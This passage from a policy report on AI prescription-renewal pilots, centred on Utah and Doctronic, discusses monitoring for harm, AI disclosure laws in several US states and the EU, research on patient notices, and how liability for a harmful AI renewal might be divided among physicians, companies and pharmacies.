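| Serious harm | One possible case | A physician reads the full log and searches for similar cases |
| New version of the supplier's model | Any change | The company repeats all tests before patients use it |

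ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, asked in his November talk who has the authority to intervene when a tool goes wrong. Health Data Management divides that authority into overriding the tool immediately, suspending its use more widely, and deciding when it can safely return. For renewals, any reviewing physician or pharmacist should be able to hold a single prescription. An on-call physician should be able to suspend a drug without asking a manager, because a weekend's delay could lead to dozens of bad renewals. The state should be able to suspend the whole service. The decision to restart is the most open to commercial pressure, since the company loses revenue every day of a suspension, so it should go to someone who is not responsible for sales. Utah could require state approval before a restart.

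Suspension should normally mean a return to prior review, with enough physicians on call to handle a sudden queue. The company also needs to list every patient who received a renewal while the fault was present, as TPP did for the practices in 2016, and contact those at greatest risk first.

Harm is the hardest signal to use. In the main trial of apixaban, about 2% of patients a year had a major bleed, so about 52 of 10,000 patients would have one in the 90 days after a renewal even if every decision were correct. Suppose that one in 50 patients takes an NSAID, that this doubles their risk, and that the AI fails to stop any of these 200 renewals when it should stop them all. That would add only about one bleed, which is too few to reveal the fault.

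The company also has to learn about bleeds that hospitals treat without knowing of the renewal service. It could message every apixaban patient after a week and again after a month to ask about bleeding and hospital visits. The sickest patients are the least likely to answer, so staff would need to phone those who don't. Many American hospitals electronically notify a patient's regular doctors of admissions, often through a regional exchange, and a renewal company could ask to receive these notices with the patient's consent.

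Insurance claims would miss fewer patients. A state with both a list of AI renewals and a claims database could compare hospital admissions after AI renewals with those after ordinary renewals for similar patients. But claims arrive months late and leave out uninsured people, who may be among the most likely to use a $4 renewal. The state would also need about 15,000 apixaban patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% rise in major bleeds over 90 days. Utah's first phase requires 250 prescriptions per medication group, so for several years claims data could detect only very large harms, and monitoring would have to rely mostly on the nightly test patients.

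## Telling patients and pharmacists that AI was used

A company's logs can show that an AI handled a prescription renewal, but the patient and the pharmacist will know only if someone tells them. Lawmakers and companies call this disclosure, a word that covers several duties, so a company can meet one and neglect the rest.

### Notice, explanation, consent and a human

- Notice is a statement that AI is involved. It protects patients from believing that a clinician wrote to them or read their case when none did, and it can prompt a pharmacist to look more closely.
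- Explanation is an account of what the AI did in this case, including the information it used and the reason for its decision. It protects a patient whose record is wrong, because she can't correct a mistake she can't see.
- Consent is the patient's agreement before the AI handles her request. It protects her freedom to choose, but only if she can refuse and still get her medicine.
- A right to a human lets the patient take her case to a clinician. It protects people whom the AI misunderstands or turns away, including those who never read the notice.

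If the AI turns down the 74-year-old woman's apixaban renewal, telling her that an AI was involved doesn't help her get the drug. She needs the reason, such as "your last kidney test was a year ago," so that she knows to get a new test. A clinician can prescribe a short supply in the meantime.

### California: messages, not decisions

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices to put a disclaimer on messages about a patient's health produced by generative AI. The disclaimer must be at the top of a letter or email, stay visible throughout an online chat, and be given at the start and end of a phone call. The message must also explain how to reach a human. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified clinician has read and reviewed the message.

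If a clinic's AI writes to the woman, "We have renewed your apixaban, keep taking one tablet twice a day", and the clinic sends the message automatically, it needs the disclaimer. If a nurse reads the message first, it needs neither the disclaimer nor the instructions for reaching a human. If it mentions only that her prescription is ready to collect, the clinic could argue that it is an administrative message, which the law leaves out. The clinic does not have to disclose in any of these cases that an AI made the decision to renew, because the law covers messages to patients and not orders to pharmacies. The law also does not regulate what the messages contain, as LexBlog points out, so a message that gives the wrong dose still complies if it has the right disclaimer.

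The exemption sensibly gives clinics a reason to review messages, but the law does not define review or require a record of it, and the reviewer's licence need not cover the subject of the message. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), 20 primary care physicians answered simulated patient messages with the help of AI drafts, a few of which contained planted errors. On average, the physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors. A patient could therefore receive a wrong message with no AI label and no instructions for questioning it. Legislators could at least require the instructions in every message, since they take up one line.

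Apart from AB 3030, California's Medical Practice Act does not require doctors to tell patients about AI, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). A later bill, AB 1979, would forbid clinics and doctors' offices to use AI to independently perform any clinical function that requires a licence, so they would have no autonomous renewals to disclose. The bill was pending in August 2026, and whether it has become law is unconfirmed.

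### Texas: two laws that overlap

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, comes closest among American laws to requiring disclosure of AI-assisted prescribing. It requires practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on a course of treatment based on the patient's record, to tell their patients. It does not exempt practitioners who review the AI's work, because it requires them to review AI-created records anyway. A Texas doctor who signs an AI-drafted prescription for apixaban would probably have to tell the patient, while a California doctor would not.

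The law doesn't specify when or how to disclose AI use. *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* (Pierce, 2025), a Texas Medical Association article, notes the same uncertainty about the second law, H.B. 149, which took effect in January 2026. But that law's text, in Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), requires health care providers to disclose AI no later than the day they first provide the service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The notice must be in plain language, but the provider may put it on a web page and give the patient a link. A link in the registration forms might therefore satisfy the law for years of prescription renewals.

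The wording of H.B. 149 is also inconsistent. The law applies if a provider uses AI "in relation to" a service, which would include an AI-written draft that the patient never sees. But the provider must then tell the patient that she "is interacting with" an AI system, which would be untrue. Pierce describes the duty as covering patients who interact with AI. A cautious clinic could write that it uses AI in some of its care, though such a broad statement is of little use.

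### Utah and the European Union

Utah's first rule, in Utah Code (2024), required disclosure whenever a person interacted with generative AI in a regulated service such as medicine. In 2025 the Legislature narrowed it to high-risk interactions. Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts collecting health data and giving medical advice as high-risk, so the change makes little difference to prescribing. The practitioner must disclose the AI in writing before a written exchange or aloud at the start of a spoken one. Other businesses need to disclose it only if the customer clearly asks. A company is safe from enforcement if its AI identifies itself at the start and throughout.

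Legislators amended the definitions in 2026 but did not change the disclosure duty. The definition of generative AI covers only systems that work "with limited or no human oversight", so a clinic might argue that the law does not cover a chat that a nurse supervises live. Doctronic could not easily make this argument, even during prior review, because its physicians check the renewal, not each reply to the patient.

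Utah places the disclosure duty on an "individual providing services in a regulated occupation", and Texas's H.B. 149 defines health care services as those that licensed individuals provide. These rules suit a doctor who uses a chatbot, but they work poorly when the AI interviews the patient and sends the order without the named physician ever dealing with the patient. Utah's contracts with the pilot companies solve this problem by placing the duty on the company.

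Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to ensure that those people know they are dealing with AI by the first interaction, unless it is obvious. This covers a prescription-renewal chatbot but not a draft that a doctor signs. The Act's two stronger duties are to tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make a decision about them and to explain the decision if they ask. Both apply only to a list of uses that includes public benefits and emergency triage. AI medical devices are high-risk under a different provision, so neither duty applies to them.

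The EU's General Data Protection Regulation goes further on decisions that software makes alone. If such a decision significantly affects someone, they can demand human intervention and contest it, and the organisation must give them meaningful information about the logic involved. Decisions based on health data also usually need the person's explicit consent. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, prescriptions might fall under these rules if a doctor signs AI drafts without reading them, though no court has yet decided this.

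| Rule | Notice | Explanation | Consent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | Yes, unless a clinician reviewed the message | No | No | Instructions for contact, with the same exemption |
| Texas S.B. 1188 and H.B. 149 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Utah Code | Yes, for high-risk interactions | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, unless obvious | No | No | No |
| EU data protection law, for decisions by software alone | Yes | The logic involved | Usually, for health data | Yes |
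| Doctronic's agreement | Yes | Use of data, but not reasons | Yes | Yes |

### Enforcement in 2026

No penalty under AB 3030 or either Texas law seems to have become public by early December 2026. Under H.B. 149, one of the Texas laws, a violation that can no longer be corrected carries a penalty of at least $80,000. But the attorney general must first give the provider 60 days to correct a violation, so a clinic that has not told patients about its AI use for a year can avoid a penalty by starting to tell them within that period, if disclosure to future patients counts as correcting the violation. Patients cannot sue under the law, but they can complain through a website that the attorney general must set up. Nearly five months after the law took effect, Mondaq's *Texas' AI Law Is Now In Effect* (2026) reported that the website was not yet live.

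S.B. 1188 allows civil penalties of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a deliberate one, and licensing boards may discipline a provider after three violations. Utah can fine a business up to $2,500 per violation. Under California's AB 3030, the state's medical boards handle violations by doctors.

Older laws may matter more than AI disclosure laws. State attorneys general are applying consumer protection and professional licensing laws to AI without waiting for new statutes, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). In October 2026 Texas sued OpenAI under the state's consumer protection law over harmful advice from ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The case isn't about disclosure in health care, but a renewal company that let patients believe a doctor read every request could face a similar deception claim,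 whether or not its state has an AI disclosure law.

### The notice in Doctronic's agreement

When a patient indicates that she wants a renewal, and before the AI discusses it any further, Doctronic must disclose four things to her. The agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists them:

1. Doctronic's name and contact information.
2. The fact that she is interacting with generative AI.
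3. Precisely how the company will use and share her data, including everything she types to the AI.
4. Her right to complain to the state office, with a phone number or web address that the office provides.

The notice must be clear and conspicuous, and the patient must acknowledge it before she can use any function. This makes her more likely to see it than a patient in Texas who is given a link. The company's proposal adds that patients will consent to take part and can request a physician's review at any point.

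The data item is likely to be the longest, and it could easily cause readers to miss the others. Much of it could be short, since the agreement already forbids the company to sell patients' data or use it for advertising, even with names removed. The complaint item is useful but incomplete. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, complaints about a licensed practitioner belong with the Division of Professional Licensing and complaints about deceptive practices with the Division of Consumer Protection. A patient who bleeds after a renewal can't be expected to know which division to contact, so the office should forward complaints itself.

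The notice does not tell patients whether a physician will read their case before the prescription goes out, which is the fact that would matter most to many of them. The same four items would satisfy the agreement in phase one, when a physician reads every renewal, and in phase three, when most go unread. The company could add a sentence about physician review and update it with each phase. It could also tell the woman that the AI has no access to her kidney results or any record of the painkillers she buys off the shelf, which she could act on.

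### Labels for pharmacists

Doctronic's proposal states that the company will clearly identify all AI-generated renewals to pharmacists, as an extra layer of clinical oversight. It doesn't specify where the label will appear or what it will say. The order also carries a licensed physician's name, so a pharmacist who didn't notice the label would take it for an ordinary prescription. *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, by the law firm Quarles, raises the question of whether pharmacies would be able to identify AI involvement readily for compliance and audits. The office's later FAQ page doesn't mention a label, and the office designs the pilots to change pharmacists' work as little as possible.

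These two aims conflict, because a label is useful only if it changes what a pharmacist does. A label that only identified the AI would be on every Doctronic order, good or bad. Pharmacists might check the first few dozen closely, find nothing wrong and stop noticing the label, as doctors do with drug alerts. A label that showed whether a physician had read the case would be more informative. During phase two, a pharmacist could then spend extra time on an unread apixaban renewal and none on an unread hay fever tablet. Even if pharmacists stopped noticing the label, pharmacies could use it to search their records for every AI renewal if a fault came to light.

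No published study seems to have tested whether labels disclosing AI use change which errors pharmacists catch. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports that some pharmacists have told the state the service is convenient when a prescription needs reauthorising, but this is not evidence about the effect of labels.

### Do patients want to know?

The usual argument for disclosure has three premises: patients want to know, they can act on what they learn, and telling them improves care or trust.

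There is strong evidence that patients want to know when AI is used in their care. Platt, Nong and colleagues (2024) surveyed American adults in *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, and about 63% answered that it was "very true" that they would want to be notified. The Pew Research Center (2023) found in *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI in Their Own Health Care* that people dislike the idea of AI diagnosing disease and recommending treatment. However, surveys like these don't show whether people would still want notification if they had to read a notice each time or wait longer for a clinician, and the answers may change as people get used to AI.

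### Can patients act on a notice?

This premise is the weakest because many people skip notices. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 university students to join an invented social network, and 74% skipped the privacy policy. The others spent about 73 seconds on a text that takes around half an hour to read, and nearly all the students missed a clause in the terms of service that gave away their first-born child. A one-line AI notice is easier to read than a privacy policy, so this result only shows a risk with long texts.

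Even people who read a notice may not change what they do. *Patient Responses to Physician Disclosures of Industry Conflicts of Interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised experiment with about 1,900 Cleveland Clinic patients. Before an appointment, some of them received a letter about their doctor's payments from industry. The letters made patients more aware of the payments but did not significantly change their trust or the number of appointments they missed. Patients may react differently to AI, but nobody appears to have tested this for prescribing.

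A notice is a poor substitute for asking patients directly, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients who request apixaban have started ibuprofen, and the notice asks them to mention shop-bought painkillers. If a quarter of them read it and half of those respond, the company learns about two or three of the 20. If the AI instead asks every patient specifically about ibuprofen, and 80% of those who take it say so, the company learns about 16.

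### Does telling patients improve care or trust?

In the Duke University study *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) showed 1,455 people replies to three kinds of patient message: a routine refill request, a question about a side effect, and a message about a possible cancer on a scan. Clinicians had written some replies and AI had drafted others, and the researchers varied what they told participants about the author. On a five-point scale, participants were about 0.3 points more satisfied with the AI's replies than with the clinicians'. Disclosing that AI had written a reply lowered satisfaction by about 0.1 points, but at least three-quarters of participants were still satisfied.

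A clinic therefore risks little by telling patients that AI was used in refill messages. However, the participants belonged to a group that advises Duke's health system, and they were judging other people's messages. Satisfaction also doesn't show whether a message was correct, and people may prefer the AI's replies just because they are longer and warmer.

The effect can be larger when the label concerns advice. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave more than 2,000 people identical medical advice and varied only its supposed source (*Influence of Believed AI Involvement on the Perception of Digital Medical Advice*). Those who thought it came from an AI, or from a physician working with one, rated it less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it. This could harm patients, for example if a label made the woman doubt her renewal and stop taking apixaban. Because only the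 label differed, it did not help people tell good advice from bad.

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports experiments, mostly outside medicine, in which people were trusted less after they admitted using AI, and less still when someone else exposed their AI use. A clinic that expects patients to find out eventually should tell them first.

The third premise therefore has little support, at least for a bare notice. But the case for disclosure doesn't depend only on benefits. A patient who believes her doctor read her file when nobody did is mistaken about her own care, and the company has profited from her mistake. She is entitled to the truth even if it makes her less satisfied. This argument requires companies to avoid giving a false impression, but not to label every piece of software they use.

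### An alert that has run unseen for years

Hospitals were using drug interaction warnings long before chatbots, and patients rarely hear about them. Under California, Utah and EU disclosure rules, nobody has to mention a warning that only the doctor sees. Texas law is less clear. S.B. 1188 doesn't define AI, and H.B. 149 covers any machine-based system that "infers" from its inputs how to generate recommendations, according to Mondaq's *Texas Joins The AI Regulation Wave*. A program that looks up a pair of drugs in a table hardly infers anything, while a model that predicts bleeding risk from the patient's record does, though the doctor may see the same red box in both cases.

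The Boston patients whose thyroid reminders stopped appearing could have acted on a leaflet explaining that anyone taking amiodarone needs regular thyroid tests, but a notice about the software would not have helped them. If a hospital told patients about every program involved in prescribing, the one notice that mattered would be hard to find in a long list. For tools like the reminder system, a general statement on the hospital's website seems enough.

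### A draft that the clinician rewrote

Suppose an AI drafts a reply to the woman, and her doctor deletes half of it, adds a warning about ibuprofen and sends it. AB 3030 does not require telling her about the AI, which is reasonable because the doctor is now responsible for the whole message. A disclaimer might also lead her to take the warning less seriously.

If the AI also recommended renewing the apixaban and the doctor agreed, the patient might care much more about who made that choice than about who typed the message. AB 3030 covers only the message, but S.B. 1188 covers the recommendation, so a Texas doctor should mention it. Neither law specifies how much AI influence requires disclosure. Even a suggestion the doctor rejects may shape what they prescribe instead. A precise threshold would be unworkable, so it is probably better to keep the AI's draft in the record and let the patient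 see it if she asks.

### A patient with no other way to renew

Consent is hardest to defend for the patients the Utah pilots most want to reach. Suppose a woman has no doctor, two days of tablets left and $4. She will accept any notice, so her click shows only that she needs the medicine. A longer notice or a second box to tick would not give her a choice.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states that patients in any active pilot can request a free telehealth consultation with a physician at any hour, without giving a reason. If a physician answers the same day, a patient's consent to the AI is real, because she could have refused without paying or waiting long, but it isn't if she would have to wait a week. The state could check by reporting how many patients ask for a physician and how long they wait. For the patient, the right to a human is worth more than the other three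 protections combined.

### Matching disclosure to risk

Public Citizen wants patients to be clearly told whenever AI is involved in their care, and made this one of its conditions in its May letter to Utah. Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, argue that the duty should depend on how much physical harm an error could cause and whether the patient could act on the information. A universal rule is easier to enforce and prevents institutions from making judgements that suit themselves. Selective disclosure keeps notices rare enough for people to see them, and the evidence on whether people read notices favours this approach.

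Its weak point is the second test, because institutions partly decide what patients can do. A clinic that offers no alternative to its AI could claim that telling patients is pointless, and would then have less of a duty to tell them than a clinic that offers one. The test should therefore be what a patient could do if the clinic offered a reasonable alternative. Patients can also act in ways that don't depend on the clinic, such as mentioning a new painkiller or going elsewhere next time.

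| Use of AI | Harm if it is wrong | What the patient could do | Suitable disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction warning that only the doctor sees | Can be serious, but the doctor still decides | Very little | A general statement on the website |
| Message that the clinician rewrote | Usually low | Little | The draft, if she asks for it |
| Draft renewal of apixaban that a physician signs | High | Mention new medicines, ask questions | Notice that AI recommended it |
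| Apixaban renewal that the AI sends itself | High | Mention new medicines, ask for a physician | Notice of who has read the case, consent, and a prompt physician on request |
| AI's refusal to renew apixaban | High | Correct an error, get a test, ask for a physician | The reason, and a physician before the tablets run out |

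## Who answers when a prescription harms

Liability is the legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying the injured person. The prospect of paying gives a company reason to ask about ibuprofen, keep its logs and let its physicians refuse a renewal. But this works only if injured patients make claims, and few do. In *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado*, Studdert, Thomas and colleagues (2000) found that 97% of patients injured by negligent hospital care in 1992 did not sue. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020) reviewed later research in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, and most of the studies showed no significant link between higher liability risk and better care. A company whose software repeats one flaw in thousands of cases may respond more strongly to liability than a single doctor would, though nobody seems to have tested this for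 prescribing.

### Four possible defendants

A patient who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed her a duty, fell short of reasonable care, and thereby caused her injury.

The signing clinician is the usual defendant. Expert witnesses tell the court what a competent clinician would have done. In a Utah case, the patient's lawyer could cite the state's Medical Licensing Board, which wrote that every refill requires reassessment. The physician could cite the state's Department of Commerce, which described its safeguards as "designed to replicate the standard of care".

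A clinician's employer is liable for the clinician's negligence at work even if the employer did nothing wrong, a rule called vicarious liability. The state describes the physicians in its pilots as the companies' employees, but Doctronic's *Terms of Service* say that affiliated medical practices provide the doctors for its video visits and that Doctronic supplies only a technology platform. If the renewal physicians work the same way, their practice would be liable for their negligence. The patient would need another argument to hold Doctronic itself liable, such as that she reasonably believed the doctor worked for it.

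Vicarious liability does not apply to AI, because the law does not recognise software as an employee, but a company can't use that to escape liability. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

The developer may be negligent in designing or testing the software. It may also face product liability, under which the maker of a defective product can owe compensation even if it took reasonable care. American courts disagree on whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, but the parties later agreed to settle. Developers also have a defence from drug cases, the learned intermediary rule, which lets a manufacturer meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient.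 The rule seems unlikely to help a company whose software sends a prescription that no doctor has read.

The pharmacy answers for dispensing the wrong drug or dose, but rarely for a prescription it filled correctly. The Utah Supreme Court held in *Schaerrer v. Stewart's Plaza Pharmacy* (2003) that pharmacists generally don't have to warn customers about a drug's ordinary risks, because that is the doctor's job. A pharmacist who sees a label identifying an AI renewal may know that no doctor has done that job, so the label could enlarge the pharmacist's duty. Federal law also treats a drug dispensed without a valid prescription as misbranded. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* summarises an article by Parikh, Gerke and Cohen that raises this problem for AI prescribing. If a court found the AI's prescriptions invalid,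 patients could cite the misbranding violation as evidence of negligence.

The state approved the formulary but is unlikely to compensate a harmed patient. Doctronic agreed to hold state officials harmless from claims arising out of the pilot.

No court appears to have decided a case about a prescription that an AI issued. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Mello and Guha (2024) had to draw mostly on disputes about ordinary software. One of the closest is *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), in which a hospital's ordering system scheduled a patient's oxygen monitoring for the next morning, although the doctor had wanted it to start immediately. The patient suffered brain damage, and a federal appeals court revived the claim against the software company. Mello told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts have not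 worked out the duties of companies like Doctronic, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

### Proving that the renewal caused the bleed

Apixaban causes some major bleeds even when everyone does their job, so the 74-year-old woman must show that the mistake probably caused hers. Suppose that she has only statistics to rely on, and that taking ibuprofen multiplies the risk of a bleed by *R*. The chance that the ibuprofen caused her bleed is:

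(*R* − 1) / *R*

If ibuprofen doubles the risk of a bleed, the chance that it caused the patient's bleed is exactly 50%, and a civil court requires more than 50%. If it multiplies the risk by 2.5, the chance is 60%. But the patient must also show that a proper question about ibuprofen would have prevented the bleed. If 80% of patients stop taking ibuprofen when a clinician tells them to, the chance that the question would have prevented it is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, so she would lose.

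Evidence about her own case could change this. It would help her if an examination found an ulcer typical of ibuprofen, or if a transcript showed that she mentioned her painkillers and the AI ignored them. The outcome may therefore depend on the log, which the company holds.

### The apixaban patient at three degrees of AI involvement

Suppose she proves causation and a court puts her losses at $400,000. Under Utah law, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, and a patient who bears half the fault or more recovers nothing.

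An AI interviews a patient and drafts a prescription renewal, and a physician reads the case and signs it. If the drug harms the patient, the physician and the employer would probably be held responsible, because the physician could see that the patient's kidney test was a year old and could have asked about painkillers. The physician's best defence is that doctors routinely rely on histories taken by nurses. Whether an AI interview deserves the same trust is unsettled, and may depend on what the physician knew about how well it worked.

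The jury might put 50% of the fault on the physician, 30% on the company for a vague question, and 20% on the woman for not mentioning the ibuprofen. She would be entitled to $320,000. If the physician's practice could not pay its $200,000, she could not collect that part from the company unless a court also held the company responsible for the physician.

If an AI renews a patient's anticoagulant on Monday, a physician reviews the case on Friday, and the patient bleeds on Wednesday, the review could not have prevented the harm, so her claim would be mainly against the company. If she bleeds two weeks later, the physician had a chance to phone her and missed it, and much of the blame shifts to the physician. The state told its medical board only that review would come "soon" after a prescription goes out, so a court would have to decide how quickly a careful physician reads an anticoagulant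 case, and it could find the company negligent for slow review alone.

If the patient's renewal was not in the sample that physicians read in the pilot's last phase, the company would probably be liable, because it designed the interview and decided to send the order. Her lawyer would need to show that a safer design was available, and could point to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's May 2026 proposal to ask about newly started NSAIDs before every apixaban refill. The named physician could still be negligent for approving a protocol without that question.

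The law is also least settled in this case. A court could compare the AI with a reasonable physician or the company with a reasonable software developer. Doctronic called refills "repetitive administrative tasks" in its proposal, but the state took the view in its May memorandum that the company is in effect exercising clinical judgement. If a court treats the claim as malpractice, Utah's special procedures for such claims and its limits on compensation for pain and suffering may apply. A product claim would avoid both but reopen the argument over whether software is a product.

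### Does Utah hold the named physician to account?

Schedule A of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic sets aside licensing enforcement against some of the physicians whose names go on the prescription renewals. The office gives the public a different impression on its FAQ page.

| | Schedule A | FAQ page |
|---|---|---|
| The physician's role | Takes part "solely by being the named prescriber" and does not deal directly with the patient or another provider | One of the licensed professionals who "carry responsibility for what the tool does" |
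| Licensing rules | The licensing division "will forgo enforcement" of rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct | The standards that apply to these professionals "are untouched" |

The two texts are compatible on a narrow reading, because the standards still exist and the division has only promised not to enforce them. The agreement also leaves patients free to sue, and Holland & Knight concludes that Utah's later agreements, which give similar relief to affiliated clinicians, do not alter the professional standard of care. But a member of the public who reads that the standards are untouched will reasonably assume that the state can discipline the physician for breaking them. The FAQ page even directs complaints about a practitioner's conduct to the same division that promised not to enforce the standards.

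The conditions of the waiver also discourage physicians from contacting patients. A physician who phones the woman about her painkillers may lose the protection, because that counts as interacting with a patient, but would keep it by never opening her case. The agreement does not specify whether reading a case, as physicians do in the first phase, goes beyond being the named prescriber. The state could fix both problems by limiting the waiver to the use of AI itself and keeping the ordinary rules for whatever the physician does or fails to do.

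Schedule A cites section 59-67-502 among the waived rules, but title 59 of Utah's code is about taxes, and the drafters evidently meant section 58-67-502 of the Medical Practice Act. The error matters little because the schedule also waives the general rules on unprofessional conduct.

### Doctronic's terms and its insurance

In its May memorandum, the office objected to parts of Doctronic's terms of service. One clause stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The same section denied that the service created a doctor–patient relationship and capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Another clause forbade users to rely on the service without a physician's prompt review, so a patient who took AI-renewed tablets without that review could have been in breach.

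American courts often refuse to enforce a patient's advance waiver of malpractice claims, so some of these terms might have failed in court. They could still have discouraged injured patients from calling a lawyer. The office wanted the malpractice clause removed. For renewals, it also wanted the cap and the denial of a doctor–patient relationship removed.

Doctronic has changed much of this. By late June, it had exempted Utah renewals from the clause about relying on the service. The version online in late November drops the malpractice sentence from the general terms and no longer applies the $200 cap to renewals. Patients have to repay the company's costs only in limited circumstances, such as knowingly giving false or materially incomplete information. That clause would not apply to a woman who forgot about her ibuprofen, but it might if she hid it.

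The general terms of Doctronic still restrict claims in other ways, although a separate article on Utah renewals overrides them where the two conflict.

- The company's total liability for renewals cannot exceed the limits of its insurance or that of its affiliated practices.
- A private arbitrator decides most disputes instead of a judge and jury. Patients can opt out, but only by writing to a San Francisco address within 30 days of first registering or agreeing to the terms. A woman who bleeds in the fifth week is too late.
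- Patients cannot join together in a class action, although a software flaw may injure many of them in the same way.
- New York law governs the terms, even for a patient in Utah.

Arbitration is a problem for the law as well as for the patient because arbitrators do not set precedents. The first disputes about AI renewals may end without a court ruling on who is responsible. Utah has rules for arbitration agreements between patients and health care providers, including a patient's right to refuse and still receive care. Doctronic could argue that it is not a provider, or that the federal arbitration law named in its terms overrides Utah's rules.

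The FAQ page states that companies must buy insurance against AI-related malpractice or self-insure before they enrol a patient. The state's published agreement with Doctronic does not appear to contain such a clause, though it requires adequate financial resources. Marketplace reports that the company claims to have a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy, and Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* also advertises insurance. Neither gives the amount of coverage, which is now also the cap on what patients can recover.

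Policies usually have a yearly limit as well as a limit per claim. If the yearly limit were $3 million and one flaw injured ten patients who each lost $1 million, the policy would pay them an average of $300,000. Many malpractice policies also cover only claims made while the policy is in force, and a patient may sue years after a start-up has closed. Self-insurance offers even less, since the company can pay only what it has left. The state could publish the policy limits and require coverage that lasts until the four-year deadline for filing most malpractice claims.

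### A name without control

Each of Nolla's acne prescriptions carries a clinician's name although no person writes it, as the company's chief executive acknowledged in HealthDay's account. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) warns in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people near an automated system can absorb the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors brought criminal charges against the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not against the company. The driver was partly to blame because she had been watching a video, but Uber had chosen to rely on one person staying alert through hours of uneventful driving.

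A physician whose name goes on thousands of renewals they never read is in a weaker position than that driver, who could have braked. This arrangement also benefits the company, because a jury that can blame a doctor may blame the software less.

Defenders of named prescribers reply that somebody has to be answerable. Patients need a person to complain about, and pharmacists need one to call. A physician whose licence is at stake may also refuse to join a badly designed programme, which software can't do. Without a named prescriber, patients could turn only to the company, which could close.

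This reply is right that a person is needed, but it does not justify naming one who has no power. A better choice is the physician who approves the protocol, if that physician can change the questions, remove a drug and suspend the service without the company's permission. It is fair to hold such a physician responsible for a missing ibuprofen question. Utah's waiver protects a physician who is in charge in name only from unfair discipline, but it also removes one reason for physicians to demand real control.

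### How ordinary people judge a clinician who uses AI

Juries decide many malpractice cases in the United States. To test how people might judge physicians who follow or reject an AI's advice, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose and the patient came to harm. The AI recommended either standard or unusual care. When it recommended standard care, participants judged physicians more favourably for accepting the advice. When it recommended unusual care, participants did not judge physicians similarly favourably for rejecting the advice and giving standard care.

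In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), participants read about a patient who sued a radiologist for overlooking an abnormality on a scan. In the version about a brain bleed, about 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved and 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI had found the bleed, 73% sided with the patient. Participants tended to be more favorable to the radiologist when they were told how often the AI was wrong.

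For a physician reviewing renewals, the safest course in front of a jury may therefore be to agree with the AI. Approving a routine renewal that the AI recommends looks reasonable, but dismissing a warning that later proves correct looks very bad, even if the physician had dismissed hundreds of false warnings that month. The pressure to agree could help if the AI's warnings are good, but it adds to automation bias when the AI misses something. The participants judged short written stories without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors, and neither study involved renewals, so the results show a tendency but can't predict verdicts.

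### Other ways to make someone pay

**Developer liability** makes whoever can correct a flaw for every patient pay for the harm it causes. The European Union has moved furthest toward this approach. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and the causal link between them, but not negligence. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume the defect or the causal link, as long as the claimant shows that it is likely.

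Those rules would help the woman with the weakest points in her case, the logs and causation. They would also apply to a company that supplied a defective model as a component of the renewal service, and a manufacturer would remain responsible for faulty updates under its control. But the directive does not cover the physician's own mistakes, which stay under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims easier in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

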